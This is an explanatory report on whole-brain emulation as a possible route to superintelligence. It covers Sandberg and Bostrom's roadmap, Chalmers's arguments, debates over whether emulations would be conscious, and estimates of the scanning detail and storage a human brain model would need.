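# Whole-brain emulation as a route to superintelligence

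## What is whole-brain emulation, and how is it supposed to lead to superintelligence?

Whole-brain emulation, informally called "uploading", is a proposed way of copying a brain into a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes the basic idea as scanning a particular brain in detail and using the scan to build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this with a human brain.

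The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field of interest. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he treats emulation as one of several routes to it, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online guide to the book. The others are artificial intelligence, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. A perfect copy of a person would be only as clever as that person, so the case for this route depends as much on what could be done with the copy as on making it. Because the copy would be software, whoever held it could run it faster, duplicate it, train it or change how it works.

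Proposals for whole-brain emulation go back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec described replacing a brain piece by piece with artificial parts until only the artificial system remained. By 1994 the economist Robin Hanson was writing about how copyable brains would affect an economy. On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a workshop where neuroscientists and specialists in brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed what would make emulation feasible, leaving aside ethics and personal identity. Sandberg and Bostrom based their 2008 roadmap on the workshop's background paper and the participants' additions, and called it a first draft about a technology that was still theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) revisits the same topics, using five organisms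 as test cases, and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Neurons, synapses and the sizes of brains

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals on branches called dendrites and sends signals out along a thinner fibre called the axon. Most neurons in a mammal's brain signal with spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the cell fires a spike if the voltage passes a threshold. Zanichelli and colleagues note that in the roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, probably only a few neurons spike, and the motor neurons appear to use signals that vary smoothly in strength.

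Neurons meet at synapses. At a typical synapse, an arriving spike releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. Some synapses affect the receiving cell strongly and others hardly at all, and this "strength" is one of the main things a brain model has to get right. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how whole groups of neurons respond.

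Repeated activity can also strengthen or weaken synapses, and neurons can grow new connections and prune old ones. Neuroscientists call this plasticity, and it is the basis of learning. The connectome is the map of which neurons connect to which, and in this report the term always means a map at the level of single synapses. It records the wiring at one moment, but not the rules by which the wiring changes or the electrical activity that runs through it.

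The sizes below come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025). The human synapse count is a lower bound from Sandberg and Bostrom.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 6,200 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | about 50 million | 0.04 mm³ |
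| Mouse, adult | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | 420–460 mm³ |
| Human, adult | about 86 billion | at least 100 trillion | 1–1.5 million mm³ |

Larger brains have more synapses per neuron. The worm has about 20, the fly roughly 360 and the human more than 1,000. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's but at least two million times as many synapses.

### Emulation and simulation

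The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that lets a modern laptop run software written for an old machine emulates that machine by reproducing what its processor and memory did with stored bits, while ignoring the electronics underneath. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes of those results at some suitable level of description.

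They also give a more formal version. Suppose the original system has a state *x* at time *t*. An update function *f* takes the current input *I* and the current state and produces the next state, and a second function *g* turns the state into output *O*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

In a brain, *x* might include the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse, *I* the signals from the senses, and *O* the commands to the muscles. A model with its own state *X* and functions *F* and *G* simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if *F* is also the same function as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This rules out a model that gives the right outputs only because *G* compensates for the wrong internal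 workings.

Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding for a brain. Even a circuit of three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that, because brains are noisy, the model's errors may only need to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then diverge from the original, but only by behaving in ways the original might have.

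Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But the diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain, so if the model is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the physical trace of the memory, if there was one, and could recall it or report that nothing was there.

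Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point about a much richer record. They estimate that everything a person could log of their experiences and actions over a lifetime would come to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, so that is about two bits per synapse, with none left to specify which two neurons each synapse joins.

When does a brain model count as an emulation at all? For this Zanichelli and colleagues introduce the term "minimal brain emulation". On their website they require that the model

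- cover approximately all the neurons in the brain,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- include a diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons (model neurons without shape, which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold), and
- run on the timescale of neuronal spiking.

"Whole brain" means at least 95% of neurons across 95% of brain volume on the website, and at least 90% of neurons in the full report. A model that passes is only a candidate, and its makers still have to measure how closely it matches the living brain.

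The five conditions do not include plasticity, although the full report treats it as one of the ways models differ. An emulation whose connection strengths never change could therefore meet all five. It might respond to the world as its original did on the day of the scan, but it would never form another lasting memory.

Superintelligence requires more than this. An older scale by Sandberg and Bostrom ranks the possible degrees of success. A "functional" emulation produces some basic activity typical of the species, such as the rhythms of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation produces the full range of the species' behaviour, including its capacity to learn, and an "individual" emulation also keeps most of the memories and skills of the source brain. Harder questions remain about whether the copy is conscious and whether it is the same person. The route to superintelligence does not obviously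 require answering either question, or even producing a recognisable individual, because a generic human-like mind that could learn would be enough to start from.

### The chain of claims

Emulation is supposed to need less theory than other ways of building an intelligent machine. Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that builders could work from a database of the brain's parts and the local update rules, which describe how each part changes from moment to moment. The builders would not have to know why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is, or how thought arises from it. However, Sandberg and Bostrom say that builders would need some understanding of function to know which data matter and to test the result.

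From there the route to superintelligence runs through five claims.

1. **Recording.** Researchers can capture everything about a brain that matters for its behaviour. In practice this means measuring its activity while the animal is alive, then preserving the brain after death, slicing it and imaging the slices to recover the wiring.
2. **Modelling.** They can turn that record into a working model with the right cells, connections and update rules.
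3. **Running.** Someone can build a computer with enough memory and speed to run the model.
4. **Embodiment.** The model can receive sensory signals from a simulated or robotic body in some surroundings, and can move that body in return.
5. **Enhancement.** The people who hold the working emulation can speed it up, copy it, train it or alter it, and at least one of these takes it far beyond human ability.

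A failure of the first claim weakens every later claim. If the record lacks something that matters, the modellers have to guess the missing values, and the product may be a brain-like simulation instead of a copy. For instance, Zanichelli and colleagues explain that wiring alone does not reveal firing rates or the timing of activity, so they also want recordings from the living brain. The claim could also fail more fundamentally, because the plan assumes that there is some level of detail, coarser than single atoms, below which fine events matter only through their summed effects. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible without it.

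Errors in the second claim carry through all the later steps. A flawed model still gives wrong outputs on faster hardware, and all its copies share the flaw. The third claim can fail to varying degrees. An emulation that ran at a hundredth of natural speed would still be a major scientific achievement, but it would think more slowly than a person, and if one copy filled the largest computer available, there would be no room to run a second. Embodiment matters because a brain model without a body has nothing to perceive and no way to act, so nobody could check its behaviour or reward it for doing better. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that emulating the brain and some parts of the body will be enough.

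The four options in the fifth claim have different requirements, so some could work even if others fail. Speeding up an emulation takes better hardware and leaves the model unchanged. Copying takes more hardware, and a frozen-weight emulation could be copied as easily as any other. Training is more demanding because it works only if the model's plasticity is right. An emulation that reproduced a person's responses perfectly but had the wrong learning rules could not be usefully trained. Altering the emulation so that it thinks better requires some idea of which changes would improve it, which is the kind of understanding the earlier steps were supposed to make unnecessary.

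### Chalmers's emulation argument

In Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers put the first part of this reasoning into premises. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The emulation argument then runs:

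1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact in lawful ways, as the parts of every other organ seem to do. He supports the second premise by claiming that computers can in principle simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and by pointing to the general progress of science in understanding and modelling biological systems. The third premise follows almost by definition, because he takes emulation to mean reproducing the brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour, and for this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. He uses "before long" loosely, to mean within centuries.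 "Defeaters" are whatever would stop people from using a capacity they have, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest.

The conclusion covers only human-level AI. To go further, Chalmers needs two more premises, that AI will lead to AI+ and that AI+ will lead to AI++, and he doubts that emulation alone can support the first. It may not be an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Better programs and learning algorithms can yield more capable machines, but past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more accurate copy of a human brain. Chalmers concludes that another method would be needed to go beyond human level, though emulations could speed its development. Large clusters of them on fast hardware might do the research, people might modify them to be more intelligent, or researchers might learn how cognition works in general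 by studying them.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Chalmers also stipulates that speed is separate from intelligence, so running the same mind faster does not make it more intelligent. Bostrom defines superintelligence more broadly and distinguishes three forms of it, each of which depends on a different part of the fifth claim.

Speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. Bostrom's simplest example, quoted in the reading notes *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is a whole-brain emulation running on fast hardware. He writes that an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain could read a book in seconds.

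Collective superintelligence relies on copying. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* entry gives Bostrom's definition of it as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system. No member has to be smarter than a person. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a later part of the same reading guide, this form does best on work that can be split among many minds working in parallel, and it improves with more members or better organisation. Digital minds would have an advantage over human institutions because one trained worker could be copied any number of times, and the copies might share the same goals.

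Quality superintelligence is the form closest to Chalmers's AI++. The EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* entry, paraphrasing Bostrom, describes it as thinking at least as fast as a human and being qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee with a thousand times as long to think, for example, would still not do algebra. An emulation could reach this form only through training or alteration. But it might do so indirectly, because Bostrom holds that each of the three forms could eventually produce the others. A large population of fast emulations, each no more intelligent than the person it came from, could work on building a better mind.

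## Could a mind work on a computer instead of in living tissue?

This question covers both whether a computer could do what a brain does, such as reason, plan and learn, and whether it would feel anything while doing it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computers can be conscious, but he treats these as separate questions. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he takes intelligence to be what a system can do, and calls a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system.

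Whole-brain emulation could lead to superintelligence even if the emulations were capable but not conscious. If an emulation designed a better computer, the design would work whether or not the emulation felt anything. Chalmers likewise argues that any system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world even if it had no inner life. Seth allows that consciousness might help to produce intelligent behaviour. If it does, a model that reproduced the brain's internal causes would also reproduce that contribution, unless consciousness acts on the brain from outside physics. Chalmers sees little evidence that it does, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

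The moral standing of emulations depends largely on whether they are conscious. Seth cites a long philosophical tradition that grants moral status to conscious beings, and he warns that conscious machines could suffer in ways people fail to recognise. If emulations can feel pain, a thousand copies of one in pain would be a thousand beings in pain. Seth also mentions a suggestion by Long and colleagues that frustrating the preferences of even an unconscious system could be wrong.

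### Can a computer do what a brain does?

People who answer yes usually rely on a claim about minds, called functionalism, and a claim about physics. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. Pain, for example, is roughly the state that injury produces and that leads to wincing, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. If they are right, different materials could support the same mind, which philosophers call substrate independence. Seth prefers "substrate flexibility", because some materials plainly could not support a mind. Computational functionalists go further and hold that the right computations are enough for a mind, including a conscious one.

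The claim about physics is that a computer can calculate the brain's dynamics accurately enough. That would be enough to reproduce the brain's abilities, even if functionalism is wrong about what mental states such as pain are. A model that produced the right outputs from the right inputs could do a scientist's work.

The physicist Roger Penrose denies that a computer could reproduce everything the brain does. His argument starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose holds that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so no set of rules, and so no computer program, can capture their thinking. He attributes this ability to quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce.

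The weak step is the claim that mathematicians can see that the statement is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that it is true *if* the rules are consistent, and a computer following the rules can prove this too. To know that the statement is true, mathematicians would have to know that the rules describing their own thinking are consistent, but people make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs. Chalmers also judges that such arguments fail.

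He adds that if the brain does use some non-computable process, engineers could perhaps build a machine that uses it too. This reply defends artificial intelligence in general better than it defends whole-brain emulation. If Penrose were right, software on an ordinary computer could not emulate a brain, and the builders would need a new kind of machine and a good understanding of the process. But human abilities show little sign of such a process. Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, points out that quantum computers can quickly factor large numbers, which neither ordinary computers nor ordinary people can do efficiently.

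A more practical objection is that brains are continuous and noisy. Voltages and chemical concentrations vary smoothly, while a digital computer stores numbers with limited precision and advances in steps. Seth notes that such a computer can only approximate continuous, random and chaotic processes. Neurons also mix signalling with chemistry and upkeep. Seth cites the philosopher Rosa Cao's example of nitric oxide, which carries signals by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so silicon neurons would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places.

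Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, that an emulation's errors should stay within the brain's own noise, convincingly answers the objection about rounding errors. A standard computer number carries about 16 significant digits, so its rounding errors are far smaller than the random fluctuations in a neuron's voltage. Chaos magnifies the rounding errors, but it magnifies those fluctuations too.

The answer works less well for errors that always push in the same direction, because they add up, while random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose a model leaves out some chemical process and so strengthens a certain kind of synapse slightly too much each time. No single error would exceed the noise, but after a million of them the emulation could be unlike anything the person might have become. To stay within the noise, an emulation therefore has to match the brain's long-run behaviour, including how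 it learns, and only comparison with living brains can establish that it does.

Seth accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be real intelligence, because intelligence is about what a system does. He leaves open the possibility that no workable simulation could reproduce some distinctively biological abilities. Chalmers, in his reply to critics, thinks it more than likely that people will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and their plasticity very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and a third for the body and its surroundings, and admits that these are guesses. The objections give no strong reason to think that emulation is impossible in principle, but it could be much harder if a lot of biological detail matters.

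### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's main argument that an emulation would be conscious begins with a living person. A tiny device learns to imitate one of her neurons and then replaces it, always giving the same outputs the neuron would have given for the same inputs. The neighbouring neurons therefore receive the same signals they would have received from the original, so she behaves as before and still says that she is conscious. Other devices then replace the rest of her neurons one by one.

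Her experience might disappear suddenly at some point, fade gradually, or stay as it was. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would take her from full experience to none. Chalmers then imagines replacing that neuron in ten or more smaller pieces. Either her experience fades gradually over those steps, or all of it depends on a tiny fragment of one cell, which he finds extremely unlikely.

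If her experience faded, at some stage she might see only in black and white while sincerely describing a red sunset. She would be conscious and function normally, but she would be badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that her experience would stay. He calls consciousness an "organizational invariant", meaning that systems with the same pattern of causes and effects have the same experiences, whatever they are made of.

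The philosopher Ned Block objects that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on living tissue, it would change as the tissue was replaced, and a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change. The best reply is that the woman in the story can study the sunset for as long as she likes, compare its colours with others and describe them all correctly, so she has not merely missed something. It would be very strange for her to be permanently wrong about her own experience with no fault in her reasoning. Chalmers concedes that such an error is possible, so his argument makes his opponents' position less plausible but does not refute it.

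The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith objects at an earlier step, the first replacement. He argues that silicon parts would never behave exactly like living neurons, because metabolism, electromagnetic fields and fine timing all affect what neurons do. Her behaviour would then change along the way, so we would not have to assume that her experience stayed the same. But the replacements do not have to be exact. If they stayed within the neurons' normal variation, she would behave in ways she might have behaved anyway, and the argument would still apply. If they could not match neurons that closely, emulation would probably fail to reproduce the brain's capacities too, so there would be no successful emulation whose experience was in doubt.

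The story has another gap near its end. It begins with separate devices in a person's head, each acting physically on its neighbours, but an emulation on a conventional computer is a program, in which a few processors may update billions of simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers treats both as having the same organisation, and some of his opponents disagree.

### Simulating a mind and causing one

The philosopher John Searle held that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. In his 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. He gives sensible answers to written questions but understands none of it, and Searle concludes that a computer following such rules would not either. He extended the point to brain emulation by imagining the man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes arranged like the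 neurons of a Chinese speaker. The pipes would copy the pattern of the brain's activity, but Searle thought that nothing in the system would understand Chinese.

In his view, brains cause consciousness through their biology, and a simulation only represents those causes. Seth makes the same distinction by pointing out that nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts the weather.

Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but adds that a simulated computer really is a computer. The slogan that a simulation is not the real thing therefore cannot settle whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like computing. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) grants that the slogan applies to static descriptions and to devices that replay a recording. It argues that critics who apply the slogan to a working brain simulation have to name the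 structure that is missing and explain why consciousness requires it. That is a fair demand, but as the paper acknowledges, it does not show that the simulation is conscious. Seth replies that anyone who is sure the simulation would be conscious has already assumed that computation is sufficient for consciousness.

### Integrated information theory

One candidate for the missing structure is the computer's physical wiring. According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain the calculation in *Integrated information theory*. The first step is to measure how much the system's present state reveals about its state one step earlier and one step later. The Next step is to divide the system into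 parts and find how much of that information the parts cannot account for. Under the theory, a patch of matter is conscious only if this integrated information is higher than in every other patch that overlaps with it. A related quantity, Φ (phi), gives the amount of consciousness, and the detailed pattern of causes and effects determines what the experience is like.

According to integrated information theory, a machine's experience depends on its own causal structure, which can differ from that of the brain it simulates. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to pairs of small systems built from simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer that perfectly simulated the other. By the theory's measures, the two did not have equivalent experiences, regardless of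 what the simulated system did. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly even neuron by neuron, without replicating human experience.

This verdict applies only to conventional computers. As Seth explains, the theory allows consciousness in any network with the right physical feedback connections, whatever it is made of. An emulation might therefore have experiences on a brain-like chip with a separate circuit for each neuron, but not when the same model ran on an ordinary processor. The two versions could describe their feelings in the same words. Supporters of the theory have to accept this, which is close to the outcome Chalmers finds so implausible in the replacement story.

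*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports another challenge from Chalmers. Integrated information theory considers every way of dividing a system into parts and keeps the one with the most integrated information, so Chalmers asks why no division of a conventional computer could qualify as conscious. Under the theory, the full physical system counts, including elements that are inactive at the time, and a virtual copy does not inherit the original's structure.

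A bigger problem is that nobody can yet calculate Φ for a brain or a real computer chip. Barrett and colleagues, who think the theory has promise, say that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that researchers have computed only proxies for it. The best-known evidence for the theory comes from experiments that stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse. The response spreads further and is more varied in conscious people than in people under anaesthesia or in deep sleep. The theory predicts this result, but so do weaker versions of it and arguably some rival theories. The theory's conclusion about computers therefore rests on its axioms and some very small model systems.

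### Biological naturalism

Seth proposes biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His argument starts from the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting the guesses when they fail. Some of these guesses concern the inside of the body and help to keep it alive, and Seth links them to emotion and mood. He then traces this self-maintenance down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves. A computer can run a program without maintaining itself, but a living cell's upkeep is hard to separate from its signalling. Seth suspects that experience depends on this upkeep. If so, an emulation would not have experiences, because it would only simulate metabolism.

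Seth says his case may be wrong altogether, and some of the published commentaries dispute its basic premises. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, supports the biological view but thinks prediction is the wrong basis for it. He argues that action is for getting things done, whether or not it makes the world less surprising. A male funnel-web spider, for example, could keep his life predictable by staying in his den, but he has to leave it to mate. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. If he is right, a machine could have them without being alive.

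Schwitzgebel gives biological naturalists two options. The first is to say that consciousness requires some ability that biology provides and computers cannot match. They then have to identify that ability, and the leading candidates, such as monitoring one's own mental states or integrating large amounts of information, look achievable on ordinary computers. The second is to say that a computer might match every such ability and still feel nothing. The second option is the one that matters for emulation, because a successful emulation would have the abilities of the original.

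Schwitzgebel objects to biological naturalism, the view that consciousness requires living tissue. If it were true, he argues, consciousness would no longer be an important psychological property, because a system could function just as well without it. He also thinks that intelligent aliens have plausibly evolved from many different materials, and that it would be odd if only creatures made like us were conscious. He considers neither point decisive. Seth observes that every known conscious system is alive, and argues that biological naturalism is therefore no more speculative than computational functionalism.

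There is no agreed test for whether an emulation is conscious. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) expects people to build thousands or millions of disputably conscious machines before anyone knows whether they feel anything. The public might come to believe that emulations are conscious anyway. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. That would be weak evidence. Seth expects convincing machines to seem conscious even to people who are sure the machines are not, much as the lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after someone has measured them.

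## What would have to be recorded from a brain?

Researchers could try to record a brain at many levels of detail, from the main connections between its regions down to the position of every molecule. A finer record takes longer to make and leads to a bigger model, but a coarser one may miss something that affects behaviour. Ideally, researchers would use the coarsest record that still contains everything that matters, but nobody yet knows how detailed that record would have to be.

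### Levels of emulation

John Fiala proposed a scale of levels at the 2007 Oxford workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it for their roadmap. The last column gives their 2008 estimates of the storage a human brain model would need at each level. A petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes, an exabyte is a thousand petabytes, and a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | Storage |
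|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in early AI programs | unknown |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the links between them | 30 megabytes |
| 3. Neuron populations | Groups of neurons and their average activity | 50 terabytes |
| 4. Spiking network | Single neurons, their spikes and the changing state of their synapses | 8 petabytes |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10 petabytes |
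| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 exabyte |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10 exabytes |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of assembled proteins | 100 exabytes |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where those proteins are in the cell | 1 zettabyte |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random motion of every molecule | 310,000 zettabytes |
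| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | unknown |

Models lower in the table need more data and computing power but less theory. A modeller at level 10 could rely on well-understood mechanics, while one at level 2 would have to know what each brain region computes, which is much of what neuroscientists are still trying to find out. Emulation is attractive because it is supposed to need little theory of that kind, so its supporters cannot simply choose the level that needs the least data and computing power.

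### Scale separation

Stopping at any level assumes that the model can summarise everything below that level. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and say that emulation depends on it. Computers have it, because a logic operation depends on whether a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1, not on the exact current. Lasers have it too, since physicists can predict how the beam builds up without following each atom. A turbulent fluid lacks it because its small-scale motion keeps affecting its large-scale motion, so nobody can predict the large-scale motion without calculating the small-scale motion as well.

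In the brain, the separation might come at the synapse, where a simple rule for how each synapse passes on signals and changes strength could replace its detailed chemistry. Or it might come slightly lower, where a model could use the concentration of a substance and ignore its individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could treat whole clusters of neurons as units. They cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating one neuron could influence a decision about a sensation. A model that recorded only a cluster's average activity might miss such an effect.

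In an informal poll, the workshop's participants mostly favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about less detailed models. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, although later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5 once people had learned what to leave out. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain and level 6 was probably necessary to capture everything its neurons compute. The poll is weak evidence, because the roadmap names only 13 participants and not all of them were neuroscientists.

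Experiments could give a better answer to how much detail is necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest modelling a small system at the highest possible resolution, then simplifying the model until its behaviour changes. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting very detailed data on worms, young zebrafish and flies for much the same reason. As of 2025, they still considered the necessary level of detail an open question.

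### What a wiring map leaves out

Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopes, which show the shapes of cells in fine detail but, as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, reveal little about their molecules. Two brains with the same wiring map could therefore behave differently.

The most obvious gap is synaptic strength. If a model gave every synapse the same strength, it would lose whatever the brain had learned by adjusting those strengths. A synapse's size helps in estimating its strength. Holler and colleagues, cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. However, Sandberg and Bostrom point out that many synapses are "silent" because they lack a common type of receptor, and that these look the same as working synapses under the microscope.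 A model based only on the images would treat them as active, so researchers would have to label the receptors before imaging the tissue.

Modellers also need to know whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next cell, since a mistake would reverse the synapse's effect in the model. In the cortex, synapses with a thick layer of protein on the receiving side are mostly excitatory and those with a thin layer seem to be inhibitory, but there are exceptions.

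Signals take time to travel, and the delay depends on the length and thickness of the axon and on its fatty insulation. A good scan shows all of these, so modellers could estimate it. Errors of a few milliseconds could still matter, because some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of less than 5 milliseconds. An emulation with the wrong delays might weaken connections that the real brain would have strengthened.

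Receptors are proteins that detect neurotransmitters and determine how a cell reacts to them. Ion channels are proteins that let charged atoms through the cell's membrane, and they help determine whether a neuron responds to input with a steady train of spikes or a short burst. At least 143 genes code for the channels that open and close with voltage, and cells combine and modify the resulting proteins into at least ten times as many variants. If a model had the right wiring but the wrong channels, its neurons would fire in the wrong patterns.

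Modellers might not need to measure every channel, because different mixtures of channels can produce the same activity. But Sandberg and Bostrom report that the mixtures that work are fairly isolated from one another, so modellers cannot expect to get a realistic neuron by guessing each value separately. A more promising shortcut is to identify each neuron's type from its shape or gene activity, then look up how similar cells behave. This might require a large catalogue, since by one estimate there are as many as 10,000 types.

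Neuromodulators cause a different problem, because they can act on cells that the releasing neuron does not touch. Sandberg and Bostrom cite simulations in which dopamine from a single release was detectable up to 20 micrometres away, where it might affect learning at other synapses. They count more than 200 known neuromodulators, with effects on mood, consciousness, learning and perception. An emulation that left them out might be stuck in one state of alertness or unable to learn from rewards.

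Hormones reach the brain through the blood and affect drives such as hunger and thirst. An emulation without them might lack ordinary motives. A model of the body could supply these signals, so this gap should be easier to fill. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body's chemistry involves 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change no faster than about once a second.

At gap junctions, channels join two neurons directly and carry electric current between them. If a model left these out, neurons that normally fire together might stop doing so. Gap junctions can be hard to see, because the two membranes are only 2 nanometres apart and the workshop expected to scan at a resolution of 5 nanometres. Sandberg and Bostrom describe them as fairly rare in mammals, though present in the retina and some parts of the brainstem.

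Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells. Some insulate axons, and others control the chemistry around synapses and can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. If glia process information in fine detail, an emulation without them would omit part of the brain's computation. Including them would increase storage at least tenfold, but computing needs would grow less because glia change slowly, over seconds.

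Sandberg and Bostrom informally rate it "very likely" that an emulation would need neuromodulators and ion channels that nobody had yet discovered, but only "possible" that it would need glia. They expect both to be fairly easy to add to a model, but a modeller would first need values for every cell. Sandberg and Bostrom call estimating such values from images the hardest and least understood part of interpreting a scan.

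### How much data would the record contain?

The finished model would be surprisingly small. Suppose each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has 2,000 synapses, for a total of about 170 trillion. This is within the range that Sandberg and Bostrom use, which runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the file lists each synapse under the neuron that receives its signals, it also has to identify the neuron that sends them. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes 37 bits, or 5 bytes after rounding up. Four more bytes could store the synapse's strength, its delay and two variables that track its recent activity. The total is then

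1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 9 bytes ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1.5 petabytes.

The neurons themselves would add less than a tenth of a petabyte, even at 1,000 bytes each. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 8 petabytes is higher mainly because they assume 1,000 trillion synapses.

The raw images would be more than a million times larger. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a human brain would divide into about 1.2 × 10²¹ cubes, each 10 nanometres wide. At two bytes per cube, that is 2.4 zettabytes, or about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025, according to an estimate they cite. The images are so large because they record the brightness of every point in the tissue, including the insides of cells and long stretches of axon with no synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues report that software can already compress such images 128-fold while still allowing accurate tracing, which would reduce the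 total to about 19 exabytes.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest processing the images as they arrive and deleting them once software has extracted the wiring. That would be risky while nobody knows which details matter. If some neglected feature of the synapses later proved essential, researchers would have neither the images nor the brain to examine. Zanichelli and colleagues expect early projects to keep enough of the original data to show structures inside cells. Researchers could also keep the slices and scan them again.

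### A particular person or a generic human

Copying a particular person requires recording the synaptic strengths that store that person's memories and habits. The builders of a generic emulation could instead use standard measurements for each type of cell and fill damaged areas with typical neurons. They could also attach a standard spinal cord, although Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the emulation might need months of subjective time to learn to control its body.

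Building a generic human emulation by averaging several brains would be hard. In small animals, researchers can often find the same neuron in every individual and combine the data. In larger brains, Sandberg and Bostrom expect that modellers will have to treat every neuron as unique, so there would be no matching synapses to average. A generic emulation would probably begin as a scan of one person, with some of the individual detail missing or wrong.

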